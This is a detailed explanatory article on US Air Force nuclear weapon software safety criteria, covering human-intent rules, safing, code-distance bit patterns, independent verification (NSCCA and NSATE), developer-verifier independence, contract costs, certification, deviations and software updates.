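| Prearming | Inadvertent transmission of the prearm command signals | 10⁻⁶ per combat delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime |
| Arming | Failure of the arming and fuzing system after prearming but before launch or release | 10⁻⁴ per prearmed weapon |
| Launching | Accidental ignition of the propulsion system | 10⁻⁷ per missile over the system's lifetime |
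| Launching | Inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile | 10⁻¹² per missile over the system's lifetime |
| Releasing | Inadvertent release or jettison with the release system locked | 10⁻⁶ per weapon station over the system's lifetime |
| Releasing | Inadvertent release or jettison with the release system unlocked | 10⁻³ per unlocking event |
| Navigation validation | Erroneous issue of the signal that confirms good alignment or navigation | 10⁻³ per missile |
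| Not a critical function | Inadvertent power or messages, other than the prearm command, at the warhead or bomb interface | 10⁻⁴ per combat delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime |

For intercontinental missiles, the arming limit applies after launch and before the missile releases its reentry vehicles. Except for navigation validation, the limits apply to normal environments. For abnormal environments, such as fires and crashes, designers must include positive safety features but don't have to meet a numerical limit.

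The strictest limit applies to a programmed launch, in which a missile enters its countdown by mistake and flies to its assigned target. A looser limit applies to accidental ignition of a motor, which is also dangerous but happens without the missile going through the launch sequence. For a force of 400 missiles, the maximum chance over the system's lifetime would be about one in 2.5 billion for a programmed launch and about one in 25,000 for an accidental ignition.

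A probability of 10⁻¹² is too small to confirm by testing, so engineers have to calculate it by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, which works only if the safeguards fail independently. This method is harder to apply to software. A worn relay fails at a measurable rate, but a programming error is present in every copy and produces the same fault whenever the same conditions arise. This may be why the software manual consists mostly of rules about design and behavior. Its nearest equivalent to the table is a requirement that developers set their own maximum acceptable rates for temporary and recoverable faults affecting critical signals.

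The table gives no figure for authorization. For aircraft, evaluators must assume that someone has already activated the authorization device, so a coded lock cannot make up for a weak design elsewhere. For ground-launched missiles, they may count the device's benefit if the user agrees not to activate it until immediately before intended use. The Air Force also has numerical standards for protecting launch and authorization codes against deliberate unauthorized launch, but it does not publish them, so program offices have to ask the Safety Center for them.

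### Two actions to proceed, one to stop

The Department of the Air Force's software manual applies the principle of human intent by requiring two distinct human affirmations before software issues the final, irreversible signal to launch or release. An operator must not be able to give either affirmation by accident. Prearming and authorization together meet this requirement, as do prearming and launch or release.

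If operators enter a bomb's Permissive Action Link code before the nuclear mission starts, that does not count as one of the two affirmations. The crew would then have to provide both during the mission, by consenting to prearm and later commanding release. This prevents a step taken on the ground hours earlier from replacing a decision made in flight.

The final signal may be automatic once the software has met the requirements for human intent. After the crew has consented, a computer can therefore calculate the exact moment to release a bomb. For an aircraft that can release several nuclear weapons, the Department of the Air Force also requires the crew to express its intent separately for each target. This normally takes a control that does not stay on by itself, but the aircraft may hold the setting if the crew consents after reaching a designated point or area.

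One person can give both affirmations unless the rules for the whole weapon system require a second person. An aircraft with several crew members needs separate consent controls, placed apart and operated by different people. A crew can arrange for one person to give consent alone, but must do so before flight. For ground-launched missiles, the Air Force used to forbid designs that let any one operator transmit the authorization "or" launch command. A memorandum of September 2023 changed "or" to "and". On its face, the new wording only prevents one person from sending both, which is a weaker restriction. The memorandum was due to expire after a year unless the Air Force put it into the manual sooner, so a missile program should confirm which version applies.

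An operator must be able to withdraw intent with a single action at any time before launch or release. The software then cancels the signals it has issued and returns to its earlier state. If the software suffers an unrecoverable failure, it must act as if the operator had withdrawn intent. The single-action rule is stricter than the one in 1994, when the U.S. Air Force asked only that cancellation take a "minimum number" of actions.

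A system should also not depend on someone intervening to prevent a critical signal. The example in the software manual is a weapon that prearms automatically unless the operator activates a switch. With that design, an operator who is distracted, injured or cut off from the controls would count as having agreed. The Department of the Air Force words this passage as advice ("should avoid"). It is firmer in its manual for whole weapon systems, where it says the prearm signal "shall be initiated only from human intent".

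Further rules keep software from signaling that intent by accident. The pattern that represents the prearm signal may not appear in the source code or configuration files in a directly usable form. The software may assemble it only after an operator acts, and must overwrite it with an unrelated value after sending it. The software also may not repair a damaged prearm signal or authorization code by guessing the missing part. It may repair them only with an error-correcting code, a mathematical method that always produces the same result from the same input.

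Controls and displays must make the operator's choice clear. Pressing the same button twice should not change "monitor" into "safe" or "lock" into "unlock", because an accidental extra press would give the opposite command. On an aircraft with several crew members, only one may control the weapon system at a time. Warnings about an abnormal weapon condition must stay on the screen until a person acknowledges them.

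### Safing and faults

Software must give safing commands precedence over all other messages, including in its queues and task priorities. It must always attempt to send one when it recognizes a failure or a withdrawal of intent, even if the weapon is about to lose power anyway. By contrast, the Department of the Air Force does not regard the speed of the other critical signals as a safety concern, since a late or lost prearm command is only a reliability problem.

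At startup, software must begin in a known safe state and check the hardware that handles critical signals. It must treat a program load as failed until it receives confirmation that the load succeeded. Each nuclear critical processor also needs its own watchdog timer, a hardware device that raises an alarm if the software stops contacting it regularly. The software must then shut down in a controlled way and return to a safe state.

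While running, the software must detect faults that could affect a critical signal, whether they come from hardware, a programming error or an attack. It must respond within the longest delay that operations can tolerate, or before an irreversible harmful event if that would come sooner. The operator must receive a report within the same period. If the software cannot recover from such a fault, or finds that someone has altered its code while it was running, it must return to a safe state and stop all critical signals.

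Taken literally, that last requirement contradicts the rule on safing. A safing command is a critical signal, so software that stopped every critical signal could not make the weapon safe. The only sensible reading is that the software must stop the signals that lead toward use but keep trying to send the safing command. Specifications should state this exception explicitly, because a developer who followed the requirement word for word could build a dangerous fault response.

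The Department of the Air Force defines a "safe state" as a condition in which someone can prove both the system's current state and how it got there. A disarmed weapon would not meet this definition if nobody could reconstruct its recent history. This helps explain why the software manual recommends that programs record the order of their previous states and allow only permitted changes between states.

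For ground-launched missiles, the absence of an "arm" signal must not count as a "safe" signal, or the reverse. Otherwise, a break in the arming line could make the system report a missile as safe when it might not be, and a break in the safing line could arm it. Each command must therefore be a separate, positive signal. When the system detects an unsafe condition, it must automatically try to make the weapon safe and remove its power.

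If a reset or processing error compromises the recorded position of the target or weapon, the software must invalidate the navigation information and inhibit arming. Data from equipment that the Air Force has not certified, such as an inertial sensor or flight control system, must be checked down to the individual bit. These checks catch badly formed messages and impossible values, but a sensor can still supply a well-formed value that is wrong.

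### Why two wrong bits must not produce a valid code

Computers represent commands and states as patterns of bits (ones and zeros). Radiation, electrical noise or a failing memory chip can flip a bit. If the codes for "safe" and "prearmed" differ by only a few bits, a small error could turn one code into the other.

The Department of the Air Force therefore restricts the bit patterns that covered software may use for critical signals, commands and states. These patterns must be complex mixtures of ones and zeros, never all ones or all zeros. Valid values should differ in as many bits as possible (the number of differing bits is called the Hamming distance), but they must not be exact opposites. An error in two bits must never change one valid value into another. Inside the software, each type of data also needs its own patterns, so that a program cannot mistake a command for a state.

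A simple numbering scheme breaks these rules. Suppose a programmer uses 1 for "safe" and 2 for "prearmed". In an eight-bit byte, these are 0000 0001 and 0000 0010. They differ in only two bits, so flipping both would turn "safe" into "prearmed".

Now suppose that the programmer chooses 0x5A for "safe" and 0xA4 for "prearmed". The prefix 0x means that the number is in base 16.

| Value | Bits |
|---|---|
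| 0x5A | 0101 1010 |
| 0xA4 | 1010 0100 |
| Positions that differ, marked 1 | 1111 1110 |

The two values differ in seven of their eight bits, so flipping two bits of either value cannot produce the other. For example, flipping the first two bits of 0x5A gives 1001 1010, or 0x9A. This still differs from 0xA4 in five bits and matches neither valid code, so the software can detect an error instead of prearming the weapon.

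If each bit had an independent one in a thousand chance of flipping, "safe" would become "prearmed" about once in a million times with the simple codes. With 0x5A and 0xA4 it would happen about once in 10²¹ times, because seven particular bits would have to flip while the eighth stayed the same. Real faults, however, often affect many bits together. Inverting a signal, for example, changes every one into a zero and every zero into a one, which is probably why the Air Force rules out exact opposites. The exact opposite of 0x5A is 0xA5. Using 0xA4 instead means the two codes differ by one fewer bit, but it protects against inversion.

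A byte soon becomes too small as the number of valid values grows. With three values, the closest pair can differ in at most five bits, because only two of the three pairs can differ at any one position, which gives at most 16 differences across eight positions. A byte can hold no more than 20 values that all differ from each other in at least three bits, the minimum needed to keep a two-bit error from turning one valid value into another, and the other restrictions reduce that number. A short code also gives little protection if a fault replaces the whole byte with a random value. The chance of getting 0xA4 would be one in 256, compared with about one in 4.3 billion for a given 32-bit code. The Air Force allows developers to combine variables to make longer codes, for example by reading two 32-bit values as one.

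Distance between codes does not stop an attacker, who can write 0xA4 directly. Messages between components therefore also need protection against deliberate corruption and forgery. If a message leaves the weapon system's immediate control, for instance by radio, the receiver must authenticate the sender.

### Editions of the software manual

In 1994 the software criteria took up about three pages of the manual for whole weapon systems. The U.S. Air Force already required a mixture of ones and zeros in critical codes, and at least two operator actions to start a critical function. At the time, it also prohibited error correction in memory that held critical routines or data, and designers could fix an error only by reloading from a stored copy. The Department of the Air Force now requires hardware that corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors in all volatile memory, the kind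 that loses its contents without power.

By June 2012 the software criteria had their own manual, AFMAN 91-119 (later DAFMAN 91-119). The Air Force issued a new edition in March 2020 and amended it on August 9, 2022. The amendment made the definition of nuclear critical software consistent throughout the manual, gave more weight to the safing command and added rules on frequent software releases.

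Another edition should have followed in 2025. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government spent three days rewriting the criteria. The Safety Center wanted to improve them, give program offices more flexibility, and keep up with new technology, cyber requirements and changing Department of Defense standards. Col. Andrew Lazar, then head of its weapons safety division, told participants that his team was there to help systems comply "without slowing you down". Segura does not mention machine learning or describe any specific change to the criteria.

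The Air Force Materiel Command reported that the conference took place in June 2025 at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The new edition had still not appeared on the official site by July 13, 2026. The only public clue to the draft is a photo caption in *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (Catanach, 2025), which describes the conference leader, software surety engineer Loren Teigland, going over changes to section 4.3.1.2. Paragraph 4.3 of the current edition has no subdivisions, so participants were probably working from a reorganized draft. A program office that has traced its requirements to the current paragraph numbers should expect to trace them again.

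## Independent verification of the software

Once a program office has traced its critical signals, it knows which software could affect the use of a nuclear weapon. The Department of the Air Force requires independent verification that this software behaves as the criteria require, in addition to the developer's own checks. It compares its approach with civil aviation and nuclear power, where regulators also call for independent verification of safety-critical software. The program office chooses the verification team, and the Air Force Safety Center approves the choice and decides how strict the verification must be.

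### Three levels of verification

In a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), a team from outside the developer's organization checks that software meets its nuclear safety requirements, assuming that any defect is an honest mistake. In a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the team does everything in an NSATE and also searches for anything else the software might do that could violate nuclear safety. It also looks for defects planted on purpose and protects its own work against sabotage.

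Nuclear safety regression testing is much lighter and applies only to updates of certified software. It can be used only if the developer has not changed the nuclear critical code and the Safety Center considers an effect on nuclear functions unlikely. The developer then normally reruns its own tests to show that critical signals still operate only when authorized and that safing commands always work.

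| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Independent team | Independent team | Developer, or another body the program office names |
| Tests | The team writes its own tests for sabotage and unintended actions | The team may reuse the developer's tests | The developer's existing tests |
| Tools | Obtained separately from the developer | Obtained separately from the developer | Shared |
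| Security | Special measures against sabotage of the verification | Industry standard | Industry standard |

A single release may need more than one level, for example an NSCCA for a changed launch routine and regression testing for the programs that exchange data with it.

### Choosing a level

Chapter 5 of the software manual gives guidelines for choosing between an NSCCA and an NSATE. An NSCCA is for software that starts, affects or validates a critical signal, and for anything that shares memory or a programmable chip with such software. It is also for software that protects the weapon system from intruders or abnormal environments without human involvement. If a person takes part in that protection, an NSATE is enough.

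NSATE also covers software that carries targeting data within the delivery platform, supplies navigation information or tests critical components before use. It covers software that only passes on critical signals if the developer wrote that software specifically for the weapon system. When a program office moves a component to a different processor or rebuilds it with changed tools, the team repeats the verification at the same level but concentrates on the effects of the change.

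The guidelines are unclear about software that only relays safing commands. Chapter 5 lists it under NSATE, but its nuclear critical status suggests that it needs NSCCA. A program office with such a component should get the Safety Center's decision before budgeting for the work.

Four components show how the guidelines work in practice.

A module that issues the prearm signal starts a critical signal, so it and any program sharing its memory need an NSCCA.

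An inertial navigation unit, which calculates position from measured acceleration and rotation, normally needs an NSATE. The program office can skip the NSATE if the unit's data can only block a launch or release and are not used in navigation validation, or if the weapon system combines the unit with an independent source that uses a different physical phenomenon, such as radar. In either case, the office should record its reasoning in the certification documents.

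The Department of the Air Force says that software fusing those two navigation sources would "most likely" need an NSCCA because it affects navigation validation. Adding a second source can therefore reduce the scrutiny of each sensor's software while increasing it for the program that combines them. The added scrutiny makes sense because the fusion program could get the position wrong even when both sensors are right.

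An updated display that exchanges messages with critical code but runs in its own memory would usually need only regression testing. The tests should focus on the interface, especially if the display sends information or commands to the critical code. If the developer must rebuild the critical program for the update, the developer should also provide evidence that the critical part is identical to the certified version.

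A display that sends nothing back can still affect nuclear surety, because people act on what they read. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2019) lists the failures that an NSCCA must rule out, including an erroneous status display that could degrade nuclear surety. A program office should therefore not assume that the Safety Center will accept regression testing for a display of weapon status.

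### How an NSCCA proceeds

The verification team works alongside the developer throughout development. It starts with the Certification Requirements Plan, which allocates safety requirements to the parts of the weapon system. The team derives high-level nuclear safety objectives from these allocated requirements, and then nuclear safety requirements that are specific enough to verify. It must show that every allocated requirement has led to an objective and that every objective comes from an allocated requirement. It must also trace the objectives to the detailed requirements, and back, in the same way.

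For example, one objective for the prearm module might be that it never sends the signal without the crew's consent. The detailed requirements might include that the code contains no ready-made copy of the signal, that the module overwrites the signal after sending it, and that a restart does not count as consent. The team would then write a procedure to check each requirement.

In a 1990s study of hazard analysis, NIST, the US standards agency, described how teams decided which parts of the software to examine most closely. They broke the software down into its lowest-level functions and rated each one's influence on each objective as high, medium or low. They entered the ratings in a matrix, along with the techniques they recommended for evaluating each function. Functions that did not affect a nuclear critical event received no further analysis. This saved effort, but a team that misjudged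 a function might never examine it again.

The verification plan sets out the team's objectives, requirements and procedures, lists its tools and describes its independence. For an NSCCA, the plan must also explain how the team will prevent sabotage and how it will record every change so that nobody can forge the record or later deny making a change. The Safety Center approves the plan before the team carries it out, but the team can submit it in parts.

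Next, the team should get its own copies of the developer's tools from the original supplier. These include the compiler, which turns source code into a program the processor can run. The developer should provide only what the team needs to duplicate the developer's environment. A tampered compiler could add instructions that are not in the source code, and a team that used the developer's copy would reproduce the tampering. Getting the tools separately does not protect the team if the supplier's own version is corrupt.

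The team then inspects the source code of the version that the program office expects to certify. Even automatically generated code should be easy to audit. The team can also use design documents and models, but not as the sole basis for its evaluation. For new software, the team may ask to see the code of connected programs if it recognizes a possible effect on safety. When the program office submits a modified version of certified software for an NSCCA, the team must analyze the changed lines and every system component that interfaces with the software.

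Inspection is generally enough to show that code complies with a design rule, but the Department of the Air Force considers running the software more likely to reveal abnormal behavior, particularly in complex systems. The final tests must run the production software on hardware equivalent to the production model, or on an emulation that the team can show is equivalent. Routine tests must use data that represent real operations, including the environments the weapon would meet between storage and its target.

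Throughout this work, the NSCCA team looks for things the software should not do. It must write its own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions. The manual's passage on the developer's procedures for the same purpose is awkwardly worded, but it probably means that the program office may show them to the team only after the team has written its own, so that the developer's ideas do not influence the search.

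This part of the work is difficult because the team has to show that something is impossible. One successful test shows that a missile will launch when it receives valid codes, but no single test can show that it cannot be launched without them. Analytic Design Laboratories makes this point in a research proposal, listed by Inknowvation, for software to help NSCCA analysts. A saboteur could write a routine that stays inactive until a particular date, which ordinary tests would never trigger. An analyst may still find the routine by reading the code, but this is mostly not possible when the behavior is hidden in a neural network's parameters.

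The team then checks that the program it analyzed is the one the developer delivered. It recompiles the source code with its own tools and compares the result with the delivered program bit for bit, disassembling the files if necessary. A mismatch could mean that the developer used a different compiler setting or delivered a different version, or that someone altered the program after the review. The comparison works only if compiling the same code always gives the same result, so the manual asks developers to make their software reproducible.

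Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Safety Certification Program* (1994), this comparison completed the NSCCA and had to take place under two-person control. The current manual says only that the team "should" make the comparison, and does not mention two people. For missile software, however, Air Force Global Strike Command requires the government to put the program under two-person control once the comparison is complete, and the program stays under it until someone decertifies or destroys the program. Without that control, one person could replace the verified copy on its way to the missile fields.

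The team's report gives the result of each procedure and the name of the person who carried it out. It must also explain how the team kept its data from the developer and what hardware it used. The Department of the Air Force requires the team to send this report directly to the Safety Center. Under Air Force Global Strike Command's 2019 instruction, the report instead goes to the missile program office, which approves it and puts it in the certification package. A program office that still follows this process should make sure that the team also sends the report directly to the Safety Center.

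When the team finds an error, it writes a discrepancy report. The Safety Center or its delegate judges the effect on safety, and the developer must fix or mitigate any defect that matters. Missile software can enter service with a known discrepancy if the discrepancy does not affect nuclear safety or surety and the safety offices at both the command and the Safety Center agree. If the software fails certification, the command must decide whether to continue the program, taking into account the time and cost of another NSCCA.

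### Keeping developers and verifiers apart

Both NSATE and NSCCA teams must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The manual sets specific rules for this but does not always give the reasons for them, so some of the threats in this table are inferences.

| Rule | Threat |
|---|---|
| The developer and the verification team may not belong to the same corporate entity or government organization. In government, they may have no common manager below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. | A manager who needs to deliver on time presses the verifiers to pass the software |
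| The developer's team may not take on a former verifier from the same program until three years after that person last worked on the verification, or for the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer. | A verifier is lenient in the hope of a job, or brings the developer knowledge of the tests |
| Verifiers may not share methods, plans, configurations or other verification data with the developer, and each must sign a nondisclosure agreement. | The developer writes software to pass known tests, or a saboteur hides code where the tests do not look |
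| The two sides may share a laboratory but may not use it at the same time. For an NSCCA, they also need a justification and government-approved oversight. | One side observes or alters the other's work |
| Verifiers must report apparent sabotage directly to the Safety Center. | Someone close to the program suppresses the finding or warns the saboteur |

A release cycle is the time between the last two official operational releases. If the Air Force fielded one version of a program in 2018 and the next in 2023, a verifier who left in 2024 could not join the developer's team until 2029.

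The ban on sharing test methods also affects discrepancy reports, which should describe the problem to the developer without identifying the procedure that exposed it. An NSATE team may use the developer's own tests, but it may not give back any versions it has improved. The ban probably makes some defects slower to fix, since the developer can't rerun the test that failed.

The employment rule has two gaps. A verifier may go to work for the same contractor immediately, as long as the job is not on the developer's team for that program, so the hope of a job could still influence the verifier. The rule also does not prevent a developer from moving to the verification team and reviewing code they helped write. The general requirement for technical independence might rule this out, but it sets no waiting period.

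All these rules concern independence from the developer, but the program office, which also wants the weapon system delivered, chooses the verification team. There are three safeguards against pressure from the program office: the Safety Center approves the team and its plan, it receives the final report directly, and the program office should provide a review of the team's activities at least once a year.

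### Minuteman and the 122 series

According to NIST, the Air Force created NSCCA to comply with one of its own regulations on nuclear systems, but NIST does not identify the regulation. At the time of NIST's study, teams derived their objectives from a Department of Defense directive and Air Force Regulation (AFR) 122-10, part of the Air Force's nuclear safety series. *USAF Standards*, a list compiled by the systems engineering training company PPI, gives the title of AFR 122-10 as "Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems". The list also includes AFR 122-9, which established a certification program for nuclear weapon software and firmware. Judging by its title, AFR 122-9 seems more likely to be the regulation that led to NSCCA, but its only edition with a known date is from August 1987, and NSCCA may be older.

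NIST describes NSCCA as combining technical analysis and testing of the software with procedural safeguards against sabotage and collusion. The safeguards were background investigations of staff, restricted access to test facilities and strict control of documents and versions. Both parts remain in the current method. NIST adds that other fields could adapt NSCCA, and MIL-STD-882B, a general military standard on system safety, listed it among the techniques for analyzing software hazards.

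In February 1994, the Air Force replaced AFR 122-9 with the instruction that required the two-person comparison. That instruction connected NSCCA closely with unauthorized launch, and required the team to use analysis and testing to reduce the potential for such threats in the software. The team also had to be financially and managerially independent, but the instruction did not mention technical independence. *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, a later Air Force standard on nuclear certification, includes all three kinds of independence. Like the 2019 missile instruction, it names independent verification and validation, a general engineering term for outside checking, as the alternative to NSCCA. The current manual uses NSATE instead.

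The link with Minuteman, the Air Force's land-based intercontinental missile, is long-standing, but the public record does not establish that NSCCA began there. Peraton, the contractor that now does this work for Minuteman III, said when it won its 2021 contract that it had supported the missile for more than 45 years, presumably counting predecessor companies. That would date the relationship to the mid-1970s, but it doesn't show that the early work was cross-check analysis or that Minuteman was the first weapon program to use the method.

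### Cost and results

The only public cost figures come from contract records. CBRNE Central reported that Northrop Grumman received a $99.12 million Minuteman III contract for work to September 2020, covering NSCCA along with other technical evaluation and independent verification. In March 2021, the Department of War announced a contract with Peraton for NSCCA and NSATE on intercontinental missile software, worth up to $360.42 million and running to March 2039. Both contractors' work took place in El Segundo, California, and Layton, Utah.

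The maximum averages about $20 million a year, but actual spending has been lower. HigherGov's *FA820721D1001*, a procurement record for the Peraton contract, shows about $55.8 million committed by early June 2026, or roughly $11 million a year. HigherGov's *FA820721D1001-FA820726FB011* (2026) covers a one-year, $6.87 million order for work on Minuteman III's operational software, with an estimated 36 full-time staff, or about $190,000 per person. None of these figures separates NSCCA from NSATE, so the public cannot tell what one NSCCA costs.

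Peraton was the only bidder, and the Air Force awarded the contract without competition because it believed only one company could do the work. Relying on one company keeps experience with an old and unusual system in one place. However, if the team began to overlook problems, the Air Force could not easily replace it.

There are no public figures for how long an NSCCA takes. The one-year order does not indicate this, because it covers continuing support rather than the review of a single release. The Air Force also has not published how many defects the method has found, how serious they were, or whether any looked like sabotage. Such findings would probably be sensitive, since they could show an attacker where the software is weak, but without them outsiders cannot judge how much NSCCA adds to ordinary testing.

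The only public remarks on missed defects come from an undated proposal by Analytic Design Laboratories. The company says that NSCCA once covered the entire program, but that tight budgets later limited it to changes and their effects on existing code. It says analysts missed some problems because they had not fully considered those effects, but it gives no number or example. The company was trying to sell tools to fix this weakness, so it had a reason to stress it. The current rule addresses part of the problem by requiring the team to analyze every component connected to modified software, but it does not require the team to re-examine unchanged code throughout the weapon system.

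## From application to certified listing, and what happens when software changes

The verification results from an NSCCA or NSATE support only one part of nuclear certification, and the Air Force requires every applicable part before a unit may operate with real weapons rather than trainers. The Department of the Air Force divides certification into design certification, which concerns equipment and software, and operational certification, which concerns the people and units that use them.

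Design certification has four components, though a small project may not need them all:

- **Compatibility.** The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center confirms that the aircraft, missile or equipment works with the weapon physically and functionally, and in the environments they share.
- **Nuclear safety design.** The Safety Center confirms that hardware and software meet its design criteria.
- **Safety rules.** The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment approves the rules that come out of the surety group's study.
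- **Technical orders.** The office that manages the system's manuals approves the procedures for operating, loading, maintaining and testing it.

For operational certification, the major command that will use the weapon system trains its crews and maintainers, certifies them under a personnel reliability program and inspects the unit. The unit must earn a "Ready" rating on its initial Nuclear Surety Inspection. The Air Force certifies a new weapon system once the first unit has done this, but each later unit must pass its own inspection before it counts as nuclear capable.

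"OPCERT" is a check that an individual critical component works as certified before a unit installs it. It does not mean operational certification in the sense used here.

### From impact statement to certification letters

The certification process has four phases, each with its own documents. The organizations responsible for each component of certification, such as the Safety Center and the using command, are called "process owners."

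| Phase | Document | Who writes it | Who approves or signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Nuclear Certification Impact Statement | Program office | Program manager |
| Identification | Basic Certification Requirements Plan | Nuclear Weapons Center's certification team | Process owners review it |
| Identification | Certification Requirements Plan | Program manager | Process owners sign, then the certification team approves |
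| Execution | Nuclear Surety Evaluation | Program manager | Safety Center reviews it |
| Execution | Nuclear Safety Design Certification Letter | Safety Center | Safety Center |
| Execution | Operational Certification Letter | Using command | Using command |
| Execution | Design and Nuclear Certification Summaries | Certification team | Commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center |
| Fielding | Release recommendation | Program manager | Using command authorizes the release |
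| Sustainment | New impact statement, if something changes | Program office | Program manager |

The impact statement describes the new system or modification and gives the program manager's estimate of its effect on certification. It must reach the Nuclear Weapons Center at least 45 days before the program office asks companies for proposals, or before an equivalent milestone. The deadline matters for software because some requirements, such as the limits on hiring former verifiers, have to go into the developer's contract.

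If the process owners see no effect on certification, the team sends a "no impact" letter and the process ends. Otherwise, the team drafts a basic plan listing the tasks and the evidence needed. The program manager expands this into the full plan, which states how and when the program office will complete each task. Approval of the full plan starts the execution phase, and any later revision needs new signatures.

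During execution, the Nuclear Weapons Center and Sandia National Laboratories, a Department of Energy weapons laboratory, decide whether an aircraft needs tests of its monitor and control system, which the crew uses to check a bomb's status, prearm it or make it safe. For an intercontinental missile, the program office does the compatibility checks and the center validates the evidence.

The program manager writes the Nuclear Surety Evaluation once the design is stable, usually before full-rate production. It compares the system with each applicable safety criterion and recommends certification, with or without restrictions. The Department of the Air Force's surety instruction requires the evaluation 120 days before a surety group study or, if there is no study, 60 days before the program needs its certification.

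The Safety Center may also ask for an independent evaluation, typically from a part of the Nuclear Weapons Center that has no responsibility for the system. This evaluation is due at least 20 days before the certification date. If a program office submits its own evaluation on the last permitted day, the independent evaluator could have only 40 days, which is not long for complicated software.

If the Safety Center is satisfied, it sends its certification letter to the Nuclear Weapons Center. The letter may restrict how units use the item, to compensate for a design deficiency or a significant hazard, and the program manager must make sure the restrictions are included in the technical orders. The Nuclear Weapons Center's commander signs the Design Certification Summary when all the required design components are complete, and the Nuclear Certification Summary when the operational work is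 also complete.

The March 2026 amendment to the certification instruction introduced a Nuclear Certification Analysis Tool for submitting and tracking applications. The chapters on the process do not mention the tool, so a program office should ask the certification team how to submit its documents.

### Why "Design" does not permit nuclear use

The results go into the Master Nuclear Certification List, a web database that the Department of the Air Force treats as the sole authority on the certification status of weapon systems, software, support equipment and facilities. Each item has the status "Design" or "Nuclear". "Design" means that the item has passed design certification but has not completed operational certification, in which a unit shows that its people can operate and maintain the item safely. Units may not use a "Design" item in nuclear operations.

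The intermediate status lets units get equipment they need for training before its nuclear certification is complete. The using command can authorize this early release only for training or conventional missions. The item arrives under a technical order or, if it modifies a certified system, a time compliance technical order, which directs units to make the change.

An aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons may therefore fly with software that the Air Force has not cleared for nuclear use. Units have to check the list, and even a "Nuclear" entry may have restrictions, which sometimes apply only to a single item identified by serial number.

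The certification team updates the list on the last working day of each month, and more often if operations require it. Nuclear units must review the changes at least monthly. Viewing the list requires a government network and credentials, which some Air Force contractors lack. Allied air forces receive a spreadsheet extract. The public cannot look up whether a software version is certified.

An item stays in the sustainment phase until the Air Force modifies, decertifies or retires it. Program offices watch for trends in inspection results and in DULL SWORD reports, which units file about nuclear safety deficiencies. The Safety Center can withdraw its design certification if analysis, testing or experience in service shows that an item is not safe enough. Any Air Force agency may recommend withdrawal.

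### Deviations and accepted risk

A program office that cannot meet one of the criteria needs a deviation. For example, if a processor handling the prearm signal lacks the hardware watchdog timer that the software manual requires, the office might propose a separate device that makes the weapon safe if the processor stops responding.

The program manager can begin by sending the using command a memorandum that explains the conflict, its effect on surety and the proposed compensatory measure. The command records whether it supports the proposal, and the program manager then sends the memorandum to the Safety Center. Without a memorandum, the program manager must send a formal request, Air Force Form 116, through the command. The Safety Center replies that the program must comply, obtain a deviation or start a change to the system or the document.

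The Department of the Air Force recognizes three kinds of deviation. A technical deviation provides essentially the same surety by other means and can last indefinitely. A temporary deviation lasts up to 12 months. A permanent deviation leaves a vulnerability that the Air Force cannot feasibly or affordably correct, and the command must review it every year.

The surety instruction is inconsistent about what a design deviation requires. One paragraph allows either formal risk acceptance or adequate compensatory measures, while another calls for compensatory measures in every request to deviate from a design requirement. Planning for both would be prudent.

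The certification instruction tells program managers to assess each shortfall under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's general standard for system safety. The standard classifies risk as low, medium, serious or high by combining the likelihood of a mishap with its severity. The surety instruction adapts this method, adding "very high", "extreme" and "existential" because the original four categories cannot adequately describe nuclear consequences. Likelihood is the probability of the event over the system's lifetime, on a scale from one in ten to one in a trillion. Severity ranges from damage to a weapon to a full-scale nuclear detonation.

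A system that meets every design criterion needs no further risk management for these purposes. If the program office relies on an alternative measure, it needs a probabilistic risk assessment showing that the total risk is no greater than "high".

The category determines who may accept the risk:

- For risks up to "high", the decision goes through the major command, and the accepting official is the same as for a conventional risk in that category.
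- For anything above "high", the surety group refers the matter to the office of the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, which identifies the proper official and obtains that person's agreement.

The command whose people will operate the system decides whether to accept the operational risk. The program executive officer, who oversees the acquisition program, cannot make that decision. If a commander approves a deviation that the Safety Center does not endorse, the Center may deny or remove certification.

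Because programming errors have no measurable failure rate, the risk figure for a software deviation may be based largely on assumptions. Changing the software will often be simpler than justifying the deviation.

Two deviations that are harmless separately can create a vulnerability together. Each year the commands report their deviations by February 15, and the Safety Center sends the Chief of Staff of the Air Force an analysis of the combined effect by March 15.

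### What a software update triggers

If a change could affect certification, the software returns to the identification phase and the program office submits a new impact statement. The Safety Center then decides how strictly the update must be verified. It can also require regression testing when a series of individually unimportant changes to uncertified components might together affect critical signals. One of the few explicit exemptions covers test equipment, where changing only the constants that set a test's pass limits does not by itself require a new NSATE.

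An operational system does not need a deviation for failing to meet criteria that the Air Force adopted after first certifying it. Once the program office modifies the system, however, the current criteria apply. Under the Department of the Air Force's software manual, if current development standards are not feasible, the developer may follow the standard used originally, which could date from 1988. This exception concerns the developer's working methods and does not appear to excuse the modified code from the current criteria for how it must behave.

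Program offices should not submit "partial" releases, meaning versions with known problems that may need correcting before certification. In the Air Force's view, submitting one saves no time, because the Safety Center certifies the release as a whole.

The technical reason is that components can interfere with each other, for instance through shared memory, so approving each one separately would not show that the combination is safe. Developers may still deliver software in stages during development, and the verification team may report its results in installments. The final version must meet every nuclear surety requirement unless the program office has an approved deviation from it.

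The program office may then field only the certified configuration. A bit-for-bit comparison can confirm that the operational copy matches it. The Air Force also recommends listing each certified software component separately. If one entry covers both certified and uncertified components, it is hard to work out later why the entry changed.

### Continuous delivery

Many commercial developers release small updates frequently and use automated tests to decide whether each one is ready. This is called continuous delivery, and DevOps and DevSecOps are common versions of it. It relies on the program's own testing being sufficient. The Department of the Air Force rejects that assumption for nuclear critical software in an attachment added in August 2022, because such releases would bypass the independent verification team and the certifying authorities.

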